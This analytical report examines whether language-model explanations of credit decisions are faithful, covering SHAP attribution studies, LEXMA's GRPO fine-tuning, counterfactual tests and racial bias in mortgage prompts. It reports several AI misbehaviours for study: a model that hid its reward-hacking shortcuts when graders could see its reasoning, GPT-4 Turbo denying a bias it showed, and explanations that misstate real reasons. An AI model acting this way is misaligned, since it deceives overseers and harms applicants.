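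One clear advantage of TabSHAP is that it uses the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", instead of a number the model writes. Written probabilities can be very coarse. When Nan and colleagues asked about hospital readmissions, GPT-4.1-mini often gave different patients the same probability, either 0.35 or 0.65. If a credit model did this, most replacements would leave the number unchanged and get an attribution of zero, while the one that changed it from 0.35 to 0.65 would get the entire attribution.

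A language model's attributions add up to its estimate as long as the same prompt always gets the same number, which should be the case at a temperature of zero. Nan and colleagues also argue that the attributions needn't add up, because the model writes its estimate as text, but the text format isn't really the problem. They used a temperature of 1. AlMarri and colleagues don't report their temperature, so some of the movement in their attributions may be random.

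### Gemma and the debt-to-income ratio

The table shows how many percentage points some inputs moved each model's estimate on average, regardless of direction, in AlMarri and colleagues' first study.

| Input | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 7.9 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Sub-grade | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 6.2 |
| Annual income | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
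| Interest rate | 1.9 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Loan term | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

All three language models relied most on the grade, LendingClub's own rating of the loan. To a large extent they were repeating the platform's assessment. AlMarri and colleagues don't report how well the grade alone would have predicted repayment, so it is hard to tell how much the language models added.

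The researchers asked each model whether a given input would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all, and compared the answers with the model's SHAP values. They discuss the answers for two inputs. Every model's answer for the sub-grade matched its SHAP values. All three models answered that the debt-to-income ratio had a negative effect, but Gemma's SHAP values were positive at high ratios. If a borrower with heavy debts asked about them, Gemma would probably answer that they had counted against the application, when they had counted in its favour.

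Gemma was also the most accurate of the three language models, so better predictions didn't guarantee better explanations. But the paper discusses only a few answers, so this one contradiction is little evidence of how common such contradictions are.

### Why the interest rate can point both ways

A higher interest rate raised LightGBM's estimate of the chance of repayment but lowered the estimates of all three language models. AlMarri and colleagues see this as a sign that the language models may depart from "classical feature logic", with implications for their reliability. However, the disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the language models are wrong.

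LendingClub set the rates itself, and lenders normally charge riskier borrowers more. Someone who knows only the rate should therefore expect a borrower with a high one to repay less often. LightGBM also knew the grade and sub-grade, so it could learn what the rate adds once the rating is known. These invented figures show how the two can differ:

| Sub-grade | Interest rate | Share of borrowers who repaid |
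|---|---|---|
| B2 | 10% | 88% |
| B2 | 11% | 90% |
| D2 | 17% | 74% |
| D2 | 18% | 76% |

Overall, borrowers with high rates repay less often, but within each sub-grade those with the higher rate repay slightly more often. Real data could contain this pattern if LendingClub changed its rates over the years. AlMarri and colleagues removed the date of the loan from the inputs, so LightGBM might have learned to associate rates that are unusually high for their sub-grade with years when more borrowers repaid. This is a guess, but retraining LightGBM with the date included would be an easy test.

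The language models had no loans to learn from and seem to have applied the general rule that high rates go with high risk. If a language model applies this rule and cites the rate as a reason against the applicant, it has explained its estimate faithfully, even if LightGBM uses the rate differently. Comparing a language model's self-explanations with LightGBM therefore can't establish whether they are faithful.

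In AlMarri and colleagues' next study, agreement with LightGBM wasn't a sign of accuracy. On the loan data, Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with LightGBM on the direction of effect for 75% of the inputs but had the lowest ROC-AUC of the four language models (0.59). Gemma agreed on 50% and had the highest ROC-AUC (0.67).

### Stated directions for 12 loan inputs

That study, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, December 2025), systematically compared directions on three prediction tasks: bankruptcy of Polish companies, repayment of LendingClub loans, and expiry of financial professionals' licences in Hong Kong.

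For each numerical input (the loan data had 12), the researchers calculated the correlation between its values and its SHAP values across 250 cases. They labelled the effect positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1 and neutral in between. They then asked the language model which label applied, once with no explanation and once with a brief rationale.

| Language model | Matches without a rationale | Matches with a rationale |
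|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| All four | 20 of 48 | 25 of 48 |

Picking labels at random would match a third of the time, or 16 of 48, so a score of 20 could easily be luck. A score of 25 would be unlikely by chance if the 48 answers were independent, but they aren't, because all four models answered about the same 12 inputs and probably share many assumptions about them. Across all three tasks, the models matched 69 of 188 directions (37%) without a rationale and 78 (41%) with one.

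AlMarri and colleagues describe the gain in agreement from asking for a rationale as moderate but consistent. "Consistent" is hard to defend, because agreement rose in seven of the 12 combinations of model and task, fell in four and stayed the same in one. On the loans, Mistral alone accounts for most of the gain.

### What the direction question measures

AlMarri and colleagues conclude that language models given no examples can't identify how an input affects their own classifications. The low scores show that a lender shouldn't rely on such answers from these four models. The scores are weaker evidence about the reasons a model gives for a particular decision, because of how the researchers asked the models.

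The model answers each question once per input, given the task and the input's name but no applicant or estimate. Its answer to "What does annual income do?" therefore mainly expresses a general belief about income, and it may treat income differently when it appears next to 20 other facts. When the model writes an explanation for one applicant, it can draw on those facts and the estimate, so the explanation could be better or worse than the general answer.

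The wording is also ambiguous. The question in the prompt is what impact the feature will have "on the classification task", and a model could reasonably answer "positive" to mean that the feature is useful for classifying. In both of the mistakes that the paper plots in detail, the model answered "positive" although the SHAP values fell sharply as the input rose, which this misreading would produce. Requiring a rationale might steer a model towards the intended meaning, which could explain part of the gain on the loans.

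In the first study, AlMarri and colleagues planned a better test. Their prompt asked for an explanation with every estimate, and they intended to compare these explanations with the same applicants' SHAP values, but they report only the answers to the general question. They have already completed the most demanding step, computing SHAP values for 250 applicants. An extractor like the ones in the previous section could list the claims in each explanation, and ordinary code could check them against the SHAP values.

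The cut-off of 0.1 also affects the scores. With 250 cases, a correlation of 0.10 has a margin of error of about 0.12, so an input near the cut-off could get a different label with another sample of borrowers. Correlation also ignores the size of an effect. In the first study, the number of open accounts moved Qwen's estimate by only about 0.1 percentage points on average. If those tiny effects consistently rise or fall with the number of accounts, the correlation will be strong and "neutral" will count as a mistake, although it is the most sensible answer. An input that matters a lot but is risky at both extremes may have a correlation near zero, so "neutral" would count as correct even though the input is important.

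Finally, the SHAP values are estimates from four orders and five background borrowers. AlMarri and colleagues acknowledge that different backgrounds could change them, and that language models are sensitive to the order and phrasing of the inputs in a prompt. Repeat runs with different backgrounds, as suggested earlier for Pratama and Tseng's system, would show how much the values change. If two runs agreed on the direction of only 80% of the inputs, we couldn't expect a self-explanation to agree with either run much more often.

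AlMarri and colleagues also recommend reporting agreement beyond chance, for example with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Zero means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Taking chance as one third, 20 of 48 gives 0.13 and 25 of 48 gives 0.28. A proper calculation would use the frequency of each label, which the paper doesn't report. If most SHAP correlations were negative, a model that always answered "negative" would agree more than one third of the time, even though its answers used no information about its own behavior.

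### Evidence that models know something about their own weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) got more encouraging results in *Self-Interpretability* by asking about a specific decision. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had random weights for five attributes, and the models saw the choices but not the weights. The researchers then showed the models new options and asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

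The researchers compared the answers with weights estimated from each model's actual choices. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original versions, which hadn't learned these preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75.

Another test by Plunkett and colleagues is closer to the situation of an untrained credit assessor, because the models chose for new characters using whatever preferences they already had. The correlations between the models' reported weights and their real ones were 0.46 and 0.40 before training in self-reporting and about 0.70 after it. Common sense could explain the correlations before training, because a model might use it both to choose and to describe the choice. Even a correlation of 0.46 means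 that the reported weights account for only about a fifth of the variation in the real ones. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Choosing between two flats with five attributes is also much simpler than estimating risk from 21 inputs.

*LAMP* (2025) asks a language model for a probability and the importance weight of each factor. It then changes those weights, asks for the probability again several times, and fits a linear model to the answers. This shows whether the probability responds to the weights, but not that the original weights produced the original probability, since the model may simply be following the new weights as instructions.

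### Would hiding the input names help?

AlMarri and colleagues suspect that feature names such as "cash", "profit" and "liabilities" lead models to state a direction that sounds right instead of the one they use. Their first proposed remedy is to replace the names with neutral labels such as f1 and f2, then restore the real names before anyone reads the explanation.

The likely cost is large. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, removed both the input names and the description of the task from prompts for several datasets, one of which was about loans. Without examples to learn from, all four language models got much worse on the loans:

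| Language model | Accuracy with names and task | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.0% | 52.5% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 68.0% | 49.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 54.5% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.5% | 34.0% |

The loss is unsurprising, since a line such as "f7: 35" does not show what the number measures. Some of the loss may come from the missing task description, which AlMarri and colleagues would keep.

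A language model that has learned from labelled loans may not need the names of its inputs. *Beyond Correctness* (Sheem, Lee and colleagues, 2026) re-examined TabLLM, a language model adapted with labelled table rows. On German credit data, hiding the names changed its ROC-AUC by only 0.003, while shuffling them among the inputs lowered it by 0.066. Shuffled names carry false information, so the drop shows that TabLLM responds to names, but it does not show that the correct names improve its predictions. A drop after shuffling therefore does not prove that a credit model understands its inputs.

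Hiding the feature names would also make AlMarri and colleagues' test unusable. Their direction question gives the model only a feature's name and a task, and the name "f7" doesn't indicate whether the feature raises or lowers the chance of repayment. If a lender hides the names only while measuring attributions, those attributions describe how the model behaves without names, which may differ from how it behaved when it made the actual decision.

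Their other suggestions seem more useful. One is to vary the order and format of the inputs and check whether the estimate and the explanation stay the same. Another is to scramble the inputs or the outcomes and confirm that the explanation no longer holds, because one that still holds after scrambling can't depend on the data. Both tests would catch explanations that only repeat general beliefs about lending.

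### Building the estimate from the attributions

Nan and colleagues avoid the mismatch between estimate and explanation by computing the estimate from the attributions. Their method, PRISM, shows the language model pairs of borrowers who differ in one input and asks for a probability for each. For the invented applicant, one borrower might have a missed payment and the other none. The difference in log-odds, averaged over several pairs, becomes the attribution φ of that input. PRISM then adds up the attributions to get the final probability:

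p = σ(φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M)

φ₀ is a starting value, such as the log-odds of the average default rate, and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. The result works much like the logistic model at the start of this report, except that the attributions come from a language model's comparisons. A list of these attributions is an exact account of how the final probability was calculated, and a template could put it into words.

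On the 300 LendingClub loans, PRISM had a ROC-AUC of about 0.65 with both models. Asking GPT-4.1-mini directly gave 0.61 to 0.64, which is too close to count PRISM as an improvement given a standard error of 0.03. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved much more, from at most 0.56 when asked directly. The method is slow, taking about 93 seconds per case for a dataset with ten inputs. It also doesn't explain the comparisons themselves, so a lender could report exactly how much a missed payment added to the assessment but not why the language model added that much.

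Nan and colleagues didn't ask their models for reasons in words, and Datta and Prahallad didn't ask Claude Sonnet 5 for them either. No published study seems to have repeated AlMarri and colleagues' comparison on a larger or newer model. Their low scores therefore apply to 2024 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. It is still an open question whether the strongest models of late 2026 describe their own credit assessments more accurately.

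## Fine-tuning a language model to decide and explain

A language model that a lender prompts but does not fine-tune may add very little to a credit assessment. When Yang combined GPT-3.5's forecasts of the return on each loan with those of a machine-learning model, the best mixture gave GPT-3.5's forecasts a weight of 1.71%.

Fine-tuning the model on past applications should improve its decisions. It might also make a small model good enough for a lender to run on its own machines. Golec and AlabdulJalil say one recent trend in credit risk research is fine-tuning only a small set of parameters, which takes less compute.

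### What to train on

Lenders rarely have a large collection of reasons written by loan officers, which would be the obvious training material, and paying experts to write thousands of explanations is expensive. A model trained on such explanations also learns how loan officers justify their decisions, which may not be how the model reaches its own.

A stronger language model can write the training examples much more cheaply. The smaller model then learns to write like the stronger one, including any tendency to give reasons that sound better than they are.

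Developers can also train the model without example explanations, by rewarding it whenever its decision is correct. Lenders have plenty of past decisions to compare the model's decisions with. However, the reward does not directly measure whether the explanation is true.

*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using both examples from a stronger model and rewards for correct decisions. The resulting system, LEXMA, decides US mortgage applications and explains each decision to either a loan officer or the applicant. Software first converts each application from a table row with 41 inputs into a short description. The model then writes private reasoning, followed by an explanation and finally "Approved" or "Denied".

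### Learning from GPT-5's explanations

In the first stage, GPT-5 wrote an explanation and a decision for each of 30,000 applications. Training then adjusted Qwen3-4B to make GPT-5's words more probable, one token at a time. The examples left out GPT-5's private reasoning, so this stage taught Qwen3-4B what to write for the reader but not how to reason to it.

Whenever GPT-5's decision differed from the lender's, the software gave it a second attempt with a new prompt that described its decision as wrong. The prompt included instructions to diagnose the mistake, evaluate the application again, and write the new explanation as if it were the first, with no hint of a correction.

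This is a strange way to produce honest explanations, because there are only two possible decisions and telling GPT-5 that one was wrong reveals the other. With the loan officer's prompt, GPT-5 got about 36% of decisions wrong on the test applications. If its error rate was similar on the training applications, roughly a third of the examples that Qwen3-4B learned to imitate came from a second attempt. In those examples, GPT-5 first reached the opposite decision from the same facts, and gave reasons for the correct one only after being told that the first was wrong.

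### Rewarding correct decisions

The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. The method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed. *A Brief Overview* (2026) explains that GRPO compares several attempts at the same case instead of using a critic, a second model that estimates how well an attempt should go.

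For each application, the model writes G complete responses. Response j gets a reward of 1 if its decision matches the lender's and 0 if it doesn't. Its advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

A_j = r_j − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

Suppose a lender refused an invented applicant, and the model makes four attempts:

| Main reason in the explanation | Decision | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
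| Debt is high relative to income | Denied | 1 | +0.25 |
| The house is old | Denied | 1 | +0.25 |
| Income is too low for the loan | Denied | 1 | +0.25 |
| Income is steady | Approved | 0 | −0.75 |

The average reward is 0.75, so the three correct responses become a little more likely and the wrong one much less likely. If all four had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from this applicant. GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but Cheng and colleagues' formula omits this step. The standard deviation here is 0.433, so dividing by it would give advantages of +0.58 and −1.73.

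Training then searches for parameters that increase the following quantity, averaged over all the responses:

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A] − β × KL

Here ρ is the probability of the whole response under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, for example, raising a good response's probability by more than 20% in one update brings no further gain. KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Clipping and the KL penalty both stop a few lucky responses from changing the model too much.

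The weakness of this reward is that the response about the old house gets the same +0.25 as the response about debt, even if the age of the house had nothing to do with the refusal. The advantage also applies equally to every token in a response, so nothing singles out the words that led to the right answer. *A Brief Overview* lists this among GRPO's limitations.

Cheng and colleagues used 15,000 applications for this stage, none of which had appeared in the first. Training took about 30 hours on two graphics cards. They tried groups of 8 and 16 responses, and the larger groups barely improved the decisions but roughly doubled the training time.

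### A second adapter for tone

The wording of a prompt can affect a decision as well as its explanation. Judging from its reported scores, GPT-5 approved about 57% of the test applications when the prompt asked for a note to a loan officer, and about 64% when it asked for a friendly letter to the applicant. A lender can't let its decisions depend on who will read the explanation.

Cheng and colleagues tried to prevent this with two adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that training adjusts while the original model's parameters stay fixed. In the common type that LEXMA uses, the adapter changes a table of weights W to W + BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while B and A together might contain only 16,000.

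The stage just described trained the first adapter, ACC, to make correct decisions. Alternating between the two prompts during training worked well, and the model afterwards approved about 74% of applications with either prompt. But its letters to applicants became less polite and harder to read, with their average reading level rising from US school grade 6.9 to 9.4.

The second adapter, TONE, was meant to fix the letters. Cheng and colleagues froze ACC and trained TONE on 1,000 applications, which took two hours. The reward had two parts:

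r = r_read + r_polite

r_read = 1 if the reading grade is 8 or lower, otherwise 0

r_polite = min(1, 4d)

The reading grade comes from the Flesch–Kincaid formula, 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59. The variable d is the share of the text that consists of polite expressions such as "thank you" and "please". A letter with a reading grade of 7 and a d of 0.15 would get 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 out of 2. Since neither part measures the reasons given, a short, polite note that explained nothing could get full marks.

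Training with this formula had the intended effect. The average reading grade fell to 6.0, and average politeness rose from 0.169 back to 0.223, its value before any training.

### Better decisions than GPT-5, but not than XGBoost

The test used 2024 records collected under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), which requires US lenders to report their mortgage applications. Lenders had approved about 75% of the applications. The F1 scores are for approvals, so precision is the share of a model's approvals that lenders had also approved, and recall is the share of lenders' approvals that the model also approved. The last column shows the share of lenders' denials that each model also denied. It is calculated from the reported precision and recall, assuming that lenders approved exactly 75% of the test applications.

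| Model | F1 | Accuracy | Denials found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving everyone | 0.857 | 75.0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 0.858 | 75.2% | 4% |
| Neural network | 0.889 | 83.3% | 69% |
| XGBoost | 0.917 | 87.5% | 77% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.922 | 88.1% | 72% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B, officer's prompt | 0.723 | 62.7% | 60% |
| GPT-5, officer's prompt | 0.730 | 63.9% | 64% |
| LEXMA, officer's prompt | 0.897 | 84.5% | 71% |
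| LEXMA, applicant's prompt | 0.893 | 82.5% | 41% |

LEXMA's F1 is 0.897 and GPT-5's is 0.730, but a rule that approves everyone gets 0.857. The logistic regression approved almost everyone. This scores well because F1 ignores correctly denied applications. GPT-5 therefore scores lower than the rule, although it found almost two thirds of the denials.

Accuracy gives a fairer picture. LEXMA's accuracy was about 9.5 percentage points higher than that of the approve-everyone rule, so fine-tuning clearly helped. The comparison with GPT-5 is still uneven, because LEXMA was trained on about 45,000 applications with known decisions, while GPT-5 was given no examples. GPT-5 also ran at a temperature of 1, the only setting its API allowed at the time, while LEXMA ran at 0. Much stronger models have come out since.

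Both tree models outperformed LEXMA. A lender that switched from XGBoost to LEXMA would lose three percentage points of accuracy, so switching would make sense only if the explanations were worth that loss.

### Friendlier letters came with more approvals

Cheng and colleagues write that tone training changed the style "without materially altering the decisions". With the applicant's prompt, F1 stayed at 0.893, but only because a fall in precision from 0.898 to 0.830 offset a rise in recall from 0.889 to 0.967.

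The share of real denials that LEXMA found fell from about 70% to 41%, and its approval rate rose from about 74% to 87%. The two-adapter design was supposed to prevent contradictions between the applicant's letter and the loan officer's note. But the officer's version still approved about 74%, so at least 13 of every 100 applicants would get a letter announcing an approval while the officer got a note recommending a refusal.

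One likely cause is that the model writes the explanation before the decision. Training it to write warm, simple letters may have made it more inclined to write good news, and "Approved" naturally follows a paragraph of good news. TONE may also have affected the decision directly, since it stays active while the model writes that word. Freezing ACC keeps its parameters from changing, but TONE can still change the model's output.

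A lender could avoid the problem by taking the decision from the officer's version and using TONE only to write a letter about it. But the letter would then justify a decision already made, which is what Cheng and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### What the human ratings compared

Three mortgage professionals each compared explanations from LEXMA and the untrained Qwen3-4B for ten applications, without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred LEXMA's in 24 of the 30 comparisons. On a five-point scale, they rated LEXMA's explanations higher on average for focusing on relevant risks (4.4 against 3.4) and for conveying the reasons for the decision (3.6 against 2.4).

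The largest gap in ratings, 3.9 against 2.2, was on whether the decision suited the application. This suggests that the professionals were partly judging the decisions. The untrained model gets more than a third of its decisions wrong, and an expert will dislike even a clear explanation of a wrong decision.

In 536 comparisons of letters, 108 people recruited online preferred LEXMA's 78% of the time. They rated it higher on all seven questions, including satisfaction (4.4 against 3.7) and the usefulness of the suggested next steps (4.1 against 3.4). But they were asked which letter they would rather receive as the applicant, and most people would rather be approved. On the test set, the final version of LEXMA approved about 87% of applications and the untrained model about 58%. If the applications used in the comparisons were similar, many participants were choosing between an approval and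 a denial. Cheng and colleagues report no separate result for pairs with the same decision.

The politeness ratings add to this suspicion. Participants rated LEXMA's letters as more polite than the other model's (4.6 against 4.1), although both models used polite expressions at the same average rate of 0.223.

An untrained model with 4 billion parameters is also easy to beat. A comparison with GPT-5's letters, or with XGBoost and a template, would have been more useful to a lender. As with the ratings in earlier studies, nobody checked whether the explanations matched what had determined the decisions.

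### Does writing the explanation first make it faithful?

Cheng and colleagues argue that LEXMA's explanation "directly drives" its decision because it comes first, and that rewarding correct decisions therefore favours explanations based on the right facts. This order at least allows the explanation to influence the decision, which was impossible with AlMarri and colleagues' prompt, where the model gave its probability before its reasons.

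But the explanation may not actually influence the decision. LEXMA writes its private reasoning before the explanation, and that reasoning may already contain a decision. The reasoning and the application also remain available when LEXMA writes its final decision, so the decision could depend on them alone. Testing this would require changing the explanation and checking whether the decision changes too, which Cheng and colleagues didn't do.

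Their view of the reward has some theoretical support. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding only the final answer also encourages correct reasoning, because good reasoning reaches the right answer more often and so receives more reward. This is fairly convincing for mathematics, where a faulty derivation rarely ends in the right number, but much less so for a decision with two possible outcomes. Half of LEXMA's training applications were approvals and half were denials, so a random guess followed by any explanation would have received the reward half the time.

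An example from Cheng and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell whether an explanation gives the real reason for a decision. An Ohio borrower with an income of $42,000 wanted $205,000 to refinance a house worth $255,000, and the lender refused. The untrained model approved the loan, while LEXMA denied it and explained that the income couldn't support the loan under debt-to-income guidelines. But the application lists the debt-to-income ratio as "not applicable", so LEXMA had no ratio to compare with a guideline, although the paper presents its explanation as based on the evidence. LEXMA may have denied the loan because the income was too low for a loan of that size, which would be sensible. It could also have learned that applications without a ratio are usually refused, and then written an explanation that sounded more like a loan officer's.

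The same description includes the minority share of the population in the borrower's census tract, which is 10%. Cheng and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and sex from the inputs to comply with fair-lending law, but left in this information about the neighbourhood's racial make-up. If it affected a decision, the reward did not favour explanations that mentioned it.

### Learning from decisions whose reasons are missing

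LEXMA's training labels are lenders' past decisions. They don't show who would have repaid, so a decision counts as correct only if it matches the lender's. If lenders in the data were too harsh on some group of applicants, training rewarded LEXMA for being just as harsh. In this respect, LEXMA models human judgement more than credit risk. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) explicitly uses reinforcement learning to model human judgement, training language models to both predict and explain people's choices.

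The public records also leave out much of what the lenders knew. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2018) withholds applicants' credit scores and the results of lenders' automated underwriting systems, and makes many other values, including the loan amount, less precise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data lack detailed credit histories and records of missed payments, and expect richer data to make the explanations more faithful.

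The gap probably also encourages LEXMA to give wrong reasons. Suppose a lender refused someone because of a credit score of 540. LEXMA can't see the score, but it is rewarded for predicting the refusal and has to write a reason. It can only choose from facts such as income, loan size and property value, so training encourages it to cite one of those. The explanation might still be faithful to LEXMA's own calculation, but it would be wrong about why the lender refused.

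Cheng and colleagues could have checked for this, because HMDA lenders also report why they denied an application, using standard codes for reasons such as debt-to-income ratio, credit history or collateral. CFPB's *Using MLAR Data* lists only the free-text version of these reasons among the removed fields, so the codes remain public, but Cheng and colleagues never mention them. The codes couldn't serve as inputs, because only denied applicants have them and they would reveal the decision. But they would show how often LEXMA's main reason for a denial matched the lender's. A match would show that LEXMA had identified the lender's reason, but not that it had accurately described how it reached its own decision. The codes would also be a readily available source of human reasons for training.

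Denial reasons will be harder to find for small-business loans. A 2026 rule removed them from the data that lenders must report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*.

### Other fine-tuned models in lending and payments

Little other published work trains a language model both to make a credit decision and to explain it. The fine-tuned models in Zandi and colleagues' mortgage study only put another model's evidence into words. CreditLLM (Yan and Zhu, 2025) answers customers' questions about loans and recommends products, but it doesn't assess risk. Software produced its training examples by expanding a small set of real credit products into Chinese prompts.

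The work most similar to LEXMA deals with payment fraud. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) trained small language models of several sizes on raw transaction data from a Chinese payment company, with rewards calculated by fixed rules. Like LEXMA's training method, the one used here, group sequence policy optimization, compares several responses to the same case. Fraud detection has one advantage over mortgage approval as a training task, because a transaction's label can record whether fraud occurred, not just an earlier decision-maker's judgment.

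### Penalising what a model writes

Cheng and colleagues suggest that lenders could add further goals to the tone reward, such as keeping prohibited claims out of the text. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives a good reason to be careful with this. It describes a training run in which the grader could see the model's written reasoning, so what the model wrote there could affect its reward. Some of the model's solutions were shortcuts that got a high score without properly doing the task.

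During training, language about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably made the model mention shortcuts less often. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

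Suppose a lender penalised the model for every explanation that mentioned the applicant's neighbourhood. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer using the neighbourhood or by no longer mentioning it, and the second is probably easier to learn. A validator reading the explanations would then lose the best clue that the model was still using the neighbourhood. Removing the neighbourhood from the inputs would be safer, though other inputs may still carry some of the same information.

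Rewards for text are less risky when software can compare the text with something known. If a language model only translates SHAP values, the reward could depend on whether it names the right drivers and states their directions correctly, much like Pratama and Tseng's checks. Leaving out a large driver would then lower the reward instead of raising it. Cheng and colleagues propose richer rewards as future work, but to use this one with LEXMA, someone would first have to compute the attributions.

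## Testing explanations by changing the application

To test explanations such as LEXMA's, a lender can change the application or the explanation, run the model again, and compare the new decision with what the explanation implied. These counterfactual tests don't require computing attributions and often take only two calls to the model per applicant, but each test detects only one kind of false explanation.

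### Changing a detail that the explanation leaves out

An explanation can be right about income and debt and still omit something that changed the decision. Suppose a lender suspects that its language model reacts to applicants' postcodes. It could test for this hidden influence as follows:

1. Take 200 past applications and make two copies of each, one with a postcode from district A and one with a postcode from district B.
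2. Give each copy to the model in a new conversation and ask for a decision and an explanation.
3. Count the pairs in which the two decisions differ.
4. Read the explanations in those pairs and count how often they cite the postcode as a reason.

These are invented results:

| | Approved in district B | Refused in district B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in district A | 130 | 6 |
| Refused in district A | 18 | 46 |

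The decisions differ in 24 pairs, with 18 favouring the applicant in district B and 6 favouring the applicant in district A. If the postcode had no systematic effect, about 12 should have gone each way, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would have a probability of about 2% under McNemar's test, the usual one for paired decisions. Overall, the model approved 68% of the applications in district A and 74% in district B.

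Explanations that cite the postcode in only 2 of the 24 pairs fail the test, because they omit a factor that changed decisions. Citing it in 22 would be a pass, although the lender may have a legal problem because the postcode affected its decisions.

McNemar's test detects an effect only when more decisions change in one direction than in the other. If 12 decisions changed in each direction, the test would show no effect, even if the postcode had caused all 24 changes. The lender should therefore also run some unchanged applications twice, to see how many decisions change by chance.

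The idea for this test comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) describes the test as adding a bias towards certain answers to the worked examples in a prompt. An explanation that doesn't reflect the bias counts as unfaithful. A credit version might show the model ten sample applications that all end in refusal. If the model then refuses an applicant it would otherwise have approved, and cites only the applicant's income, its explanation is unfaithful.

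*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that planted hints have less and less effect on newer models, so a model may pass the test only because it ignored the hint. Lenders can test explanations better by changing details that real applications contain, such as names and addresses.

### Race, names and neighbourhoods in mortgage prompts

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, reports the best-known credit experiment of this kind. The researchers wrote six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications, combining two races with three credit scores. GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for them. Among applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage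 points.

The gap shrank to 1.3 points when the prompt replaced the stated race with a name that most people associate with one race. Naming a city with a large or small Black population did not significantly change approvals, but it slightly affected interest rates.

Bowen and colleagues prompted the models to reply with only two numbers, so there were no explanations to check. The closest thing to one is GPT-4 Turbo's answer when the researchers asked whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications. It replied that its responses didn't take personal characteristics into account, which the experiment showed to be false.

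Adding an instruction to "use no bias" removed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and about 60% of its interest rate gap. Cook and Kazinnik (2025) found racial differences in open models in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*. They warn that such instructions may mask bias without removing it. They adjusted the models' internal activations instead, which reduced the differences by 33% on average.

*Hidden in the Reasons*, by Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), supports their warning. It used 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. The researchers made a second version of each application by changing only the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income to those of a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income in the same metropolitan area. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then approved or refused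 each version, choosing their reasons for refusal from the nine standard HMDA codes.

Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the New York applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods, but 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was changed to a mostly white one. Telling it to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap across all states and groups from 12.0 to 5.6 points. However, it also began to cite credit history more often in its explanations for the minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history.

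Mistral-7B refused the original and altered applications at nearly the same rate, so it would have passed a test of its decisions alone. But among New York applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods that it refused in both versions, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and only 7.7% of the versions with a white neighbourhood.

Agarwal and colleagues rightly criticise "Other" as vague and hard for an applicant to contest, but it may also have been the most accurate answer available. None of the other eight codes covers the neighbourhood, so "Other" was the only code that fitted if the model had counted the neighbourhood against the applicant. Asking for reasons in free text would show whether Mistral's answer was vague only because no specific code fitted, or would have been vague anyway.

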